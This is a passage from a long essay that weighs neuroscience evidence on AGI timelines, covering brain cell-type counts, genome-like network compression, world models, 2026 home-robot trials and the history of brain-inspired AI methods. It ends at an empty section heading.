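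The newest evidence comes from counting types of cells. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, discusses recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they use. The atlases show thousands of types across the brain, with the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Different areas of the cortex mostly repeat the same types. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied, and one estimate allowed for as many as 1,000 types there.

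Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law, in which the number of cell types *T* in a region depends on its number of neurons *N*:

T = c × N^k

They find that *k* is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. If one region has 100 times as many neurons as another, it has only 10 times as many cell types when *k* is 0.5, but about 250 times as many when *k* is 1.2. In their account, evolution enlarges the learning subsystem by copying existing units, while each new instinct needs new cell types. Marblestone gives a plausible reason why instincts need them. To connect two particular neurons without learning, the genome has to mark them with molecules that recognise each other, and cells with different molecular markers count as different types.

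The counts fit the two-subsystem theory well, but they aren't independent support for all of it. Chen and Macosko took the idea of the subsystems from Byrnes and thank him for helping with the writing. The thalamus is also one of the regions with great variety, although Byrnes thinks one of its main functions is to take part in the cortex's learning algorithms.

More importantly, a cell type in the brainstem may have nothing to do with rewards. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, in which the brainstem coordinates dozens of muscles and keeps food out of the airway. An AGI that works at a computer doesn't need circuits for swallowing, breathing or controlling body temperature. AGI would therefore probably need less of the steering subsystem than the number of cell types suggests.

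Other experiments do link specific cells to drives. Stimulating certain groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itching, nausea or a state like loneliness. Electrical stimulation in or near the hypothalamus and midbrain has made human patients feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. These results support the idea that evolution built in social feelings as well as hunger and pain, though stimulating one region also affects connected areas.

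### Giving a network a genome

Zador ended his paper by suggesting that if a small genome forces evolution to keep only the most useful wiring rules, a similar bottleneck might help artificial networks learn rapidly. His laboratory tested the idea five years later.

Shuvaev and colleagues used two networks, a large one that did the task and a much smaller one that served as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ten binary digits, somewhat like the molecular markers on a real cell. The small network took the labels of two neurons as input and gave the strength of the connection between them as output. Repeating this for every pair could set all the weights in the large network.

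In each round, the large network practised the task briefly, and the small one then learned to reproduce the resulting weights as well as it could. The researchers used this imperfect copy as the starting point for the next round. After about 500 rounds, they had a "genome" that produced a working network immediately.

Their first task was recognising handwritten digits, for which the large network had 636,010 parameters:

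| Starting point | Parameters in the "genome" | Accuracy before any further training |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | none | about 10% |
| Genome, compressed 1,038 times | 613 | 79% |
| Genome, compressed 322 times | 1,973 | 94% |
| For comparison: the fully trained network | | about 98% |

On a harder task with colour photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% after full training. So a few simple rules can specify a network that performs well at "birth". But the brain would need far more compression, by a factor of about 600,000, if the genome encoded every connection in the cortex and elsewhere.

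The results on learning were more disappointing. On the photographs, the network with a genome started at a higher level but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached that level. When the researchers switched from digits to pictures of clothes, the genome slowed learning slightly, as though the network first had to unlearn the digits.

Other transfers went better. A genome made from the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as well as copying all the weights did, although the genome was 92 times smaller. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy about one and a half times as fast with the genome as with copied weights. A simulated running cheetah also adapted faster with a genome when gravity increased by half. Without one, the cheetah had often learned odd tricks, such as sliding on its back, which worked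 badly under the stronger gravity.

For the timing of AGI, the failure to speed up learning in the photograph test matters more than the good start, because trained models already start with plenty of ability but don't learn new things as easily as people do. The method also has to train the large network in order to produce the genome, so it compresses the results of training rather than replacing it.

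More recent attempts to give networks a better start or a richer training signal have also had modest results. Early training on grids of cells and feedback from larger models in the BabyLM competition both helped far less than inborn structure and rewards would have to if they explained most of the difference between children and LLMs. Both methods are also poor imitations of what Marblestone has in mind, since neither offers dozens of rewards that switch on in a planned order.

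The marking schemes that AI companies buy from experts are specialised rewards too, and they have made models more useful. But each scheme mostly improves one skill, whereas an inborn interest in other people helps a child learn almost everything. Nobody yet knows how to write many rewards that would help a machine learn so broadly.

### A short recipe can be hard to find

Optimists have good reasons to think that the brain's learning algorithm is simple. Byrnes points out that humans invented quantum mechanics, which has nothing to do with how our ancestors lived. An algorithm that relies on very general regularities, such as the fact that things often consist of other things, might be capable of this, but he can't see how a huge collection of special tricks could be. Some of the brain's inherited detail also seems unnecessary, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and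 people have lived independently and held jobs without a cerebellum.

The step from animals to humans may have been small too. Zador writes that there is no evidence that the human brain relies on any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. Marblestone leans towards thinking that the cortex already had the potential for human intelligence, and that new social instincts made a larger cortex worth having. If so, a researcher who understood the mouse cortex would understand most of what makes human intelligence possible.

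However, a recipe's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible recipes only 1,000 bits long, or about 10³⁰¹, so nobody could find the right one by trying them all. If 1% of the genome described the brain's learning rules and rewards, that would be 7.5 megabytes, or 100,000 lines of code with 75 characters each. A team of programmers could easily write that much if they knew what to write.

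Evolution found the brain's inborn structure by testing what Zador calls "countless quadrillions of individuals" over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra's evolution anchor tries to estimate how much computation that search took. Engineers haven't managed to repeat the search. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, artificial evolution has not yet become a systematic way of discovering powerful network designs.

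But evolution's long search doesn't show that people need a long one. Evolution wasn't directed at general intelligence, and its only feedback was how many offspring survived. Researchers can reason about a design, measure exactly where it fails and copy features of brains. However, the neuroscientist György Buzsáki argues that concepts borrowed from AI and psychology are made up, and that scientists should start from the brain and develop a new vocabulary. If he is right, "reward function" and "learning algorithm" may be the wrong concepts to guide the search.

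Byrnes acknowledges that the argument does little to narrow down when AGI will arrive. He thinks researchers might understand the learning subsystem well enough to build an AGI within 5 years, or 20, or 100. He objects only to people who are certain that it can't happen soon. This is a reasonable conclusion to draw from the genome's small size, which makes an early discovery possible without making it likely.

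AGI may not need most of the steering subsystem. Marblestone had argued that babies need social instincts to learn from other people, but he conceded to Patel that LLMs learned language without them. He thinks a powerful system might need only a few drives, such as curiosity, and perhaps even fewer if it starts as a trained LLM. Marblestone says Byrnes expects that a system could become highly intelligent with far fewer inborn rewards than it would need for human-like ethics. If so, AGI would be easier to build soon, but making it safe would be harder.

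Marblestone's hypothesis could still be right despite this concession, because he proposed it to explain how people learn from so little data, and LLMs learned language from far more words than a child hears. Inborn rewards may be what lets a child learn language from a few adults, even if a system trained on the whole internet can learn it without them. If so, they matter for AGI mainly where data is scarce, such as in a job a system has to learn from a few weeks of experience.

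Marblestone tentatively expects AGI in roughly ten years. He doesn't claim that LLMs can't reach it, but he is wary because they look "weirdly different" from what he knows about brains. He says he would have been more confident if systems such as AlphaZero, which plan ahead with a model of their game, had produced the same abilities. This judgement about resemblance doesn't include an estimate of how long the missing rewards would take to write, and the progress of LLMs without them is some evidence that his ten years could be too long.

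## Bodies, action and models of the physical world

AlphaZero can plan ahead because the rules of its game fix exactly what each move does. A kitchen has no such rulebook, so an animal or a robot has to learn what happens when it pushes, lifts or drops something. AI systems are much worse at this than at passing exams. Pessimists take this weakness as a sign that AI lacks something all other intelligence depends on. Some optimists think robots are catching up quickly, and others think AGI doesn't need to be able to handle physical objects.

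### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec pointed out that computers easily do things people find hard, such as chess and calculus, but struggle with things people do without effort, such as walking or catching a ball. Moravec's explanation, like Sutskever's later one, was that evolution has had far longer to improve seeing and moving than abstract reasoning, so people inherit much of what they need to walk and find it easy.

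A lack of data may also explain why movement is hard for robots. The internet contains trillions of words but very few records of how much force it takes to lift a full saucepan. Engineers may need decades if movement is hard because evolution needed so long to get it right, but if robots mainly lack data, a rich company could collect it within a few years.

Zador and colleagues count dealing with the physical world among AI's three main gaps, and they want better designs rather than just more data. One principle they take from biology is that bodies and brains evolve together. A fly's visual system, for example, suits the way the scene moves past during its particular kind of flight. A good body also reduces the brain's work. Tendons store energy during one part of a stride and release it in the next, and a fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. Most robots, by contrast,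 are rigid, and separate teams design their bodies and software.

Their other principle is that animals learn by predicting the results of their own actions. Infants first watch, then discover that their movements have effects, and later experiment. A child has lifted many things before she learns the word "heavy", while an LLM learns the word without having lifted anything. Some neuroscientists go further and think every level of the cortex predicts its input and passes on only the errors in its prediction, though Zador and colleagues acknowledge that the direct evidence for this is contested.

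A famous experiment from 1963 supports the idea that learning about the physical world takes acting as well as seeing. Richard Held and Alan Hein kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to judge depth. The passengers didn't put out their paws when they approached a surface and didn't avoid a steep drop, but they needed only about two days of moving around freely in the light to catch up.

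### Hawkins and learning by movement

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the Palm Pilot handheld computer before he turned to neuroscience, bases his theory of intelligence on movement. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the human cortex consists of about 150,000 similar columns of cells, and that each column learns models of complete objects. When a fingertip touches a cup, the column connected to that fingertip records what the finger feels and where on the cup it is. Each movement adds another pair of location and sensation to the column's model of the cup.

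Recognition works the same way. A curved surface could belong to a cup, a bottle or a ball. If the finger moves down and finds a flat base, that rules out the ball, and a handle identifies the object as a cup. Columns for other fingers and for patches of the retina narrow down the possibilities at the same time. The columns reach agreement by a kind of vote, which is why one glance or one grasp is often enough.

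Hawkins thinks people learn abstract subjects with the same machinery. In his view, a mathematician who applies an operation to an equation moves to a new place in a space of ideas. This makes the theory relevant to AGI but weakens it as an argument that AGI needs a body. Hawkins accepts that a machine could move through a virtual space, for example by following links on the web. An LLM agent that runs a program, reads the error message and edits the code arguably moves through such a space already, although doing so doesn't change its weights.

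The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Hawkins's company Numenta, is turning the theory into software called Monty. In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues at the project tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. It identified the objects and their orientation, learned new ones without losing the old, and needed far less computation to train than a conventional vision network. The theory predicts these strengths. But recognising rigid objects is a small task, and Monty has no language and can't do household chores. Nobody yet knows whether its advantages would remain in a system with as wide a range of abilities as an LLM.

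### Language and reasoning in the brain

Pessimists also base an argument on brain scans and brain damage. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, finds each volunteer's language network by scanning their brain while they read sentences and then lists of made-up words. Certain areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond much more strongly to the sentences. These areas respond little or not at all when people do arithmetic or solve puzzles, which activate other networks.

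Patients with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, provide stronger evidence, because a scan can't show whether a brain area is necessary. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who could no longer reliably tell who did what to whom in a simple sentence but could still do subtraction, where the order of the numbers also matters. Other patients with aphasia can play chess or work out what someone else believes. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson conclude in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought.

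Zador and colleagues cite this separation between language and thought as a reason to doubt that an industry focused on language will find everything intelligence requires. Because the two are different in people, mastering language does not guarantee that a machine can think, and fluent text is weak evidence of good reasoning.

The aphasia patients show that thought can continue without language, but a network might still learn to reason from text. Text records the work of the whole brain, including the parts that do arithmetic and plan journeys, and working out a proof helps to predict its last line. Training on language also doesn't force an LLM to behave like the brain's language network. Fellous and colleagues' workshop report treats the separation of language and thought as an open question for AI design. It grants that LLMs trained on computer code and human feedback manage some forms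 of reasoning, though small changes to a problem can still cause them to make mistakes.

Networks may even develop a similar division by themselves. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues gave LLMs Fedorenko's test with sentences and made-up words. A small share of the units responded mainly to sentences, and switching those off damaged the models' language much more than switching off the same number of random units. The team found comparable units for reasoning in some models but not in others. The human separation therefore shows how one reasoning system is organised, and an LLM might end up organised similarly or quite differently.

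### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to pursue an alternative to LLMs. He argues that people and animals learn most of what they know about the world by watching and acting, and that little of this knowledge is ever written down. A cat can plan a jump because it has a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to the cat's own actions.

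He also argues that generating text token by token is inherently unreliable. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that *n* tokens all stay on course is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With *e* at one in a thousand and 2,000 tokens, that is about 14%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected. Reasoning models often backtrack after a mistake, and they now solve problems with solutions many thousands of tokens long, so this part of his case has become less convincing.

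His proposed replacement is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A system that predicts video pixel by pixel wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter. A JEPA predicts a summary instead:

1. An encoder *E* turns the current scene *x* into a list of numbers.
2. A predictor *P* takes those numbers, and the action *a* if there is one, and estimates the numbers for a later or hidden part of the scene, *y*.
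3. A second encoder, *E′*, turns the real *y* into numbers.
4. Training adjusts *E* and *P* to reduce the difference:

L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖

The encoder can drop the fluttering leaves, which makes prediction easier, but it could also drop everything. If both encoders gave the same numbers for every scene, the error would be zero and the system would have learned nothing. One remedy is to make *E′* a slowly updated average of past versions of *E* and to send no corrections through it directly.

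Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta tested the approach on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip. Then they trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm to learn the effects of the arm's movements. To carry out a task, the system receives a photograph of the goal, predicts the results of many possible movements, and chooses those whose predicted result is closest to the photograph. It makes the first of these movements, then plans again.

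The team ran it on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, and compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 65% | 10% |

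Each figure is based on only about 20 attempts. Photographs of the intermediate stages helped the system with the longer tasks. It took about 16 seconds to plan each movement and was sensitive to the camera's position. Meta's researchers reported in 2026 that a successor, V-JEPA 2.1, raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points.

The results support LeCun's claim that a world model makes a robot adaptable. They give less support to the idea that a machine has to learn through its own actions, because V-JEPA 2 was trained almost entirely on other people's videos, and even its 62 hours of robot-arm data were recordings. The work also came earlier than Zador and colleagues projected. Their roadmap puts world models that predict the results of actions, tested on physical robots, five to ten years away. LeCun isn't pessimistic about every route to AGI. At Davos in January 2025,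 he predicted a new paradigm in AI design within three to five years.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In their October 2026 draft, Zador and colleagues claim that the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner that regularly needs rescuing, that AI can't clear a dinner table and wash the dishes, and that no system can crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. The first claim is about what people own and is still true, but the other two are about what robots can do, which changed quickly in 2026.

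In July the robot maker Sunday published a test of its robot folding laundry in unfamiliar homes. According to Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the robot had no training in those homes and no help while folding. The test covered nine types of garment but left out socks and underwear. In September Figure, another robot maker, tested its robot on three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robot had practised each chore elsewhere, but all the toys, towels and bedding were new to it, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). Figure gave no credit for partly finished chores and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜* gives the results for each chore.

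| Chore | Attempts | Success | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday: fold and stack one garment | 785 | 99.1% | none |
| Figure: make a bed | 420 for all three chores | 67% | counted as failure |
| Figure: fold towels | | 62% | counted as failure |
| Figure: put away 13 to 15 toys | | 40% | counted as failure |

The companies' figures are closer than they look, because Sunday scored single garments and Figure scored whole chores. LeCun's formula suits this case better than it suits text. A robot that put each toy away successfully 94% of the time, and couldn't recover from a failure, would clear fourteen toys only about 42% of the time. Sunday's robot would get through a load of 20 garments without a failure about 83% of the time. At its median speed of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, that load would take about 44 minutes.

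Both companies ran and graded their own tests, and both want to sell robots. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that independent experts haven't reviewed Figure's results. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure itself says general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

The comparisons within each test are the most useful evidence about timing. Sunday gave versions of its model the same final training but different amounts of earlier training on recordings of people. The version with no earlier training succeeded 96% of the time in familiar surroundings but 14% in new ones. Training on an eighth of the recordings raised success in new surroundings to 90%. In the 30 homes, Figure's full version succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 9% for the version without such training. In both cases, more data closed much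 of the gap with no change to the network's design. This favours the data explanation of Moravec's paradox but doesn't rule out a role for better bodies. Sunday designs its robot, recording equipment and model together, so it already follows some of the advice of Zador and colleagues.

Robots have made less progress with dishes. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes two robots from the Chinese company GigaAI working in a model apartment in Wuhan, where one heats a breakfast, clears the table and loads a dishwasher. This demonstration has no reported success rate, though the first 100 robots have entered testing in households. An academic system, *MobiAgent* (2026), opened a door, threw away bottles and cleaned a table, in that order, in 20% of its attempts, while the model it started from never succeeded. So the claim about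 the dinner table may not hold for long, at least if the robot can use a dishwasher, but none of these trials comes close to making the omelette.

Products now reaching customers still rely on people for much of the work. 1X sells a home robot called NEO for $20,000. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that NEO does only basic chores alone, and that for anything unfamiliar the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee steers it using a virtual-reality headset. Cooking is blocked entirely at first. In an early test by journalists, NEO needed more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, even with a person controlling every movement.

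### A language model with a robot arm

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that was not built for robots. People soon found, to their surprise, that it could steer a robot arm by specifying exact positions for the gripper. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how an OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap arm and some brushes, and after five tries it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

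Nvidia's researchers tested Astra on simulated tasks without training it on robot data. It completed 74.8% of them, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊* (2026). Each success cost about $36 in computing. A cheaper way of running Astra completed 66.3% but took over 18 seconds per decision, whereas specialised models take milliseconds.

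Averages like these depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looked at RoboDojo, another simulated test that Astra briefly led. Astra excelled at tasks that need some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as putting tubes in a rack. Specialised models were good at the precise tasks and struggled with those that need general knowledge.

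A later test with a simulated humanoid shows the extent of this weakness and is another example of Moravec's paradox. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that nine leading language models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate program kept it balanced. All nine navigated a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts with a dishwasher they racked five dishes. When they did lift a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

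Some of the fault lies in the connection between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment with real robot arms in which better control software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from 5 attempts out of 10 to all 10, with no change to the model. Brains control some movements without using their slowest part. The reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns, for example, takes about 10 milliseconds and doesn't involve the cortex. Zador and colleagues recommend the same layered arrangement for robots. A large model could decide what to do while a small, fast one on the robot moves the fingers, and engineers can build that without understanding much more about the brain.

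### Whether desk work needs a body

If AGI has to do physical work such as housework, this gap could well be the last to close. Zador and colleagues expect robots that can operate independently in ordinary human surroundings in 10 to 20 years, but they add that forecasts of that length tend to be too cautious. The trials of 2026 suggest that this one may be too. But a robot that folds shirts well is still far from being able to do a plumber's job, and Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* warns that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years.

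If AGI only has to do work that people do at a computer, most of the gap matters only if a system needs physical experience to learn to reason well. Fellous and colleagues suspect that it does, but the evidence is mixed.

Pessimists can point out that a network can predict well and still have a poor model of what it is predicting. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It almost always gave valid turns, but the map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Someone who had driven around the city would have known another way. In a similar failure in the humanoid test, seven of the nine language models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile. That may reflect clumsy control more than a poor grasp of the word "fragile",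 since a person steering an unfamiliar robot might break the dish too.

Optimists can point to a network that learned a good model from symbols alone. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board. They could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they changed that activity, the network chose moves that fitted the altered board. A board of 64 squares is much simpler than a city, but the result shows that a network can learn a model of something from text-like data describing it. Astra's success with robot arms is evidence on a larger scale, although its training wasn't limited to text.

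Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that prevents many of them from ever walking, score in the normal range on intelligence tests. This counts against the view that reasoning depends on a lot of physical activity. It doesn't rule out that reasoning needs some, because these children can move their eyes and usually their hands, and they inherit brains that evolved in moving bodies.

Even if reasoning needs some physical experience, the system doing the reasoning may not have to collect it. V-JEPA 2 learned to control an arm from videos and a few days' worth of recordings, and Figure and Sunday trained their robots largely on recordings of people. Developers can add the same kind of data to the training of a model that will only do computer work. Pessimists about computer-based AGI therefore need the stronger claim that a system has to act in the world itself and learn from the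 results. So far, the best evidence against that claim is the robots that learned mostly by watching.

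## How earlier gaps between brains and machines were closed

Robots that learn chores from recordings are learning in a way that animals mostly don't. AI has also closed several older gaps, and how it did so is some evidence about the gaps that remain. In at least one case, engineers copied a finding about the brain. In others, they had the idea before neuroscientists found anything like it, or used a method that brains may not use.

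Researchers disagree about how much neuroscience has contributed to AI. Zador and colleagues trace AI's main ideas to neuroscience. Samuel Gershman, who studies computation in the brain at Harvard, concludes in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that ideas mostly went from AI to neuroscience.

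### From the visual cortex to AlexNet

The clearest case of borrowing from the brain is the convolutional network, a design for recognising images. In 1959 and 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Cells they called simple responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while cells they called complex responded to such an edge anywhere in a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell gets its input from many simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions.

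In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a network called the neocognitron. One layer of units looked for small patterns everywhere in the image, and the next tolerated small shifts in their position. Further pairs of layers combined the patterns into larger ones. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network of this kind to read handwritten digits from US zip codes.

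The central calculation slides a small filter of weights *w* over the image *x*. The output at position (*i*, *j*) is

y(i, j) = f( Σₐ Σ_b w(a, b) × x(i + a, j + b) )

The weights are the same at every position, so a network that learns to detect a vertical edge in one corner can detect it everywhere. Reusing weights also leaves much less to learn. LeCun's network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights.

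Brains can't share weights like this, because two cells in different parts of the cortex have no obvious way to keep their synapses equal. LeCun kept the layout of the visual cortex and replaced the part that a computer could do better. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, a cognitive science article, also credits signal processing and optimisation methods, and describes the biology as an influence rather than a complete recipe.

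Convolutional networks became the dominant method in computer vision only in 2012, when AlexNet won a contest to label photographs. Its five best guesses left out the right label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs on two graphics chips.

AlexNet came fifty years after Hubel and Wiesel's second paper. The last 23 of those years, after LeCun's first network, went largely into waiting for faster chips and bigger collections of labelled pictures. Developers now have plenty of both, so a similar discovery about the brain would probably reach a product much sooner today.

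### Reward prediction errors in programs and monkeys

Many dopamine cells seem to follow an equation that measures errors in predicted reward. AI researchers were using this equation before anyone matched it to the brain. Richard Sutton published the method, called temporal-difference learning, in 1988. It corrects each prediction using the next one instead of waiting for the final result. For example, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 30% on Thursday and 70% on Friday. The increase of 40 percentage points suggests that Thursday's forecast was too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecaster would raise it by a tenth of that difference, giving 34% the next time a Thursday looked the same. The forecaster could make this correction on Friday, before knowing whether it would rain.

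Around the same time, Wolfram Schultz was recording from dopamine cells in monkeys that received juice after a signal such as a light. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their activity dropped at the moment it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that Sutton's error term behaves the same way. Once the light predicts one unit of juice, the error is +1 when the light appears, 0 when the juice arrives as expected, and −1 if the juice doesn't arrive.

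Before this result, Gerald Tesauro of IBM had already used temporal-difference learning in TD-Gammon, a 1992 program that taught itself backgammon and soon approached the level of the best human players. Adam Marblestone told Patel that such parallels between AI and the brain are one reason he expects the vocabulary of AI to help explain the brain.

Researchers disagree about where reinforcement learning came from. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link* traces it to control theory and a mathematical planning method called dynamic programming, and says the link to dopamine came later. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* (2023) credits psychology and neuroscience with the foundations. Psychology deserves some credit, because Sutton had a degree in it and had worked with Andrew Barto on models of how animals learn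 that one event predicts another. Experiments on behaviour therefore helped, and they are much easier to run than experiments on neural circuits.

In 2017 DeepMind researchers improved a game-playing program by having it predict the whole range of rewards it might get instead of only the average. Three years later, a team from DeepMind and Harvard reported that dopamine cells in mice differ in how large a reward they predict, as they would if brains also represented the whole range.

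### Replay in DeepMind's Atari player

People often cite DeepMind's Atari program, first presented in 2013, as an example of brain-inspired AI because it learned from replayed memories. It stored its most recent million frames of play and repeatedly learned from small random batches of them. DeepMind's 2015 paper calls this mechanism biologically inspired. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had earlier researched the hippocampus, where brains replay recent experience.

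Long-Ji Lin published experience replay as a technique for reinforcement learning in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported signs of replay in sleeping rats, so the engineering idea didn't depend on that finding. Engineers also had their own reason to use it. Successive frames of a game are almost identical, so a network that learns from them in order adjusts too much to whatever is on the screen. Replay trains the network on random batches of past frames, which mix different situations. In the game Breakout, DeepMind's program scored about 317 points with replay and about 10 without it.

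The resemblance to the brain is loose, because rats tend to replay events in order, whereas the Atari program picked moments at random. Biology's main contribution was probably a reason to think the technique was worth trying. *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) claims roughly this much for neuroscience, saying that a new kind of biological computation would be an excellent candidate for AI if researchers found it to be critical for some mental ability. Such a hint can save engineers years of searching, but they still have to write a program that works.

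### Backpropagation without a counterpart in the brain

Mathematicians and engineers had worked out backpropagation by the 1970s without deriving it from observations of brain cells. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Rumelhart was a psychologist, so the study of the mind again played some part.

Neuroscientists soon doubted that brains could do anything like it. Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after helping discover the structure of DNA, was a prominent critic in 1989. One difficulty is in how the error reaches the earlier layers:

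eₗ = (Wᵀ eₗ₊₁) × f′(zₗ)

Here *eₗ* is the error assigned to the units in layer *l*, *zₗ* is their total input, and *W* contains the weights from layer *l* to the next layer. The *T* means the same weights carry errors backwards. A synapse passes its main signal in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths.

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the feedback weights in a neural network needn't match the forward weights exactly. Backpropagation sends errors backward through *Wᵀ*, the transpose of the forward weights. They replaced *Wᵀ* with fixed random weights, and their networks still learned simple tasks, because the forward weights gradually adjusted until the random feedback became useful. This makes it more plausible that brains do something similar, but nobody has shown that they do.

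*How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* (2022) recounts that early models that strictly mimicked neural processes performed badly, so computer scientists turned to mathematics and engineering. Hebb's rule, for instance, strengthens a connection when the cells on both sides are active together, regardless of whether the network's answer was right. Backpropagation instead adjusts connections to reduce the network's error, and it made it possible to train networks with many layers.

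The best historical example for optimists is the learning method behind nearly all of today's AI, which engineers developed without finding out how the brain learns. Pessimists can reply that this method may be worse than the brain's in ways that matter, possibly including AI's need for so much data.

### Does attention come from neuroscience?

The transformer depends on an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Token *i* then takes information from token *j* in proportion to

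aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where *d* is the length of the query and key lists. The output for token *i* is the sum of all the values *vⱼ*, each multiplied by *aᵢⱼ*. In "the cup fell off the shelf and it broke", this lets the token "it" take most of its information from "cup".

Zador and colleagues trace the attention mechanism in transformers to a principle of the cortex, that a brain must direct its limited processing to the inputs that matter. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, disputes this. In people, attention selects information according to expectations and intentions, while a transformer calculates how strongly every pair of words is related. The essay also calls the transformer's operation biologically implausible. Most steps in a neural network multiply activity by weights, much as synapses might, but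 attention multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be difficult for neurons.

The history mostly supports The Transmitter's view. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced attention in machine translation with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio in 2014, later told Andrej Karpathy that the idea came partly from translation exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. Bengio suggested the name "attention" late in the writing of the paper. The idea was inspired partly by human behaviour and owed little to knowledge of the cortex.

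The transformer also replaced a design that was more like a brain. About ten years ago, according to The Transmitter, recurrent networks seemed the way forward for language. They take in words one at a time and carry an internal state from each word to the next, as circuits in the brain do. But when they learned from long texts, the error signal often faded or grew out of control as it passed back through the steps. The transformer, introduced in 2017, avoided this by processing all the words together and labeling each with its position.

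These dates show how rarely AI had to wait for neuroscience:

| Idea | Matching finding about brains | Early use in AI | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1959–1962 | 1980 | 2012, AlexNet |
| Temporal-difference learning | 1997 | 1988 | 1992, TD-Gammon |
| Replay | 1994 | 1992 | 2013, Atari player |
| Backpropagation | none confirmed | 1986 | 2012, AlexNet |
| Attention | disputed | 2014 | 2017, transformer |

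Only convolution clearly depended on an earlier discovery about the brain. The time from early use to breakthrough ranges from 3 to 32 years, and someone else could reasonably choose different dates. That range is too wide to predict how long the next idea will take.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

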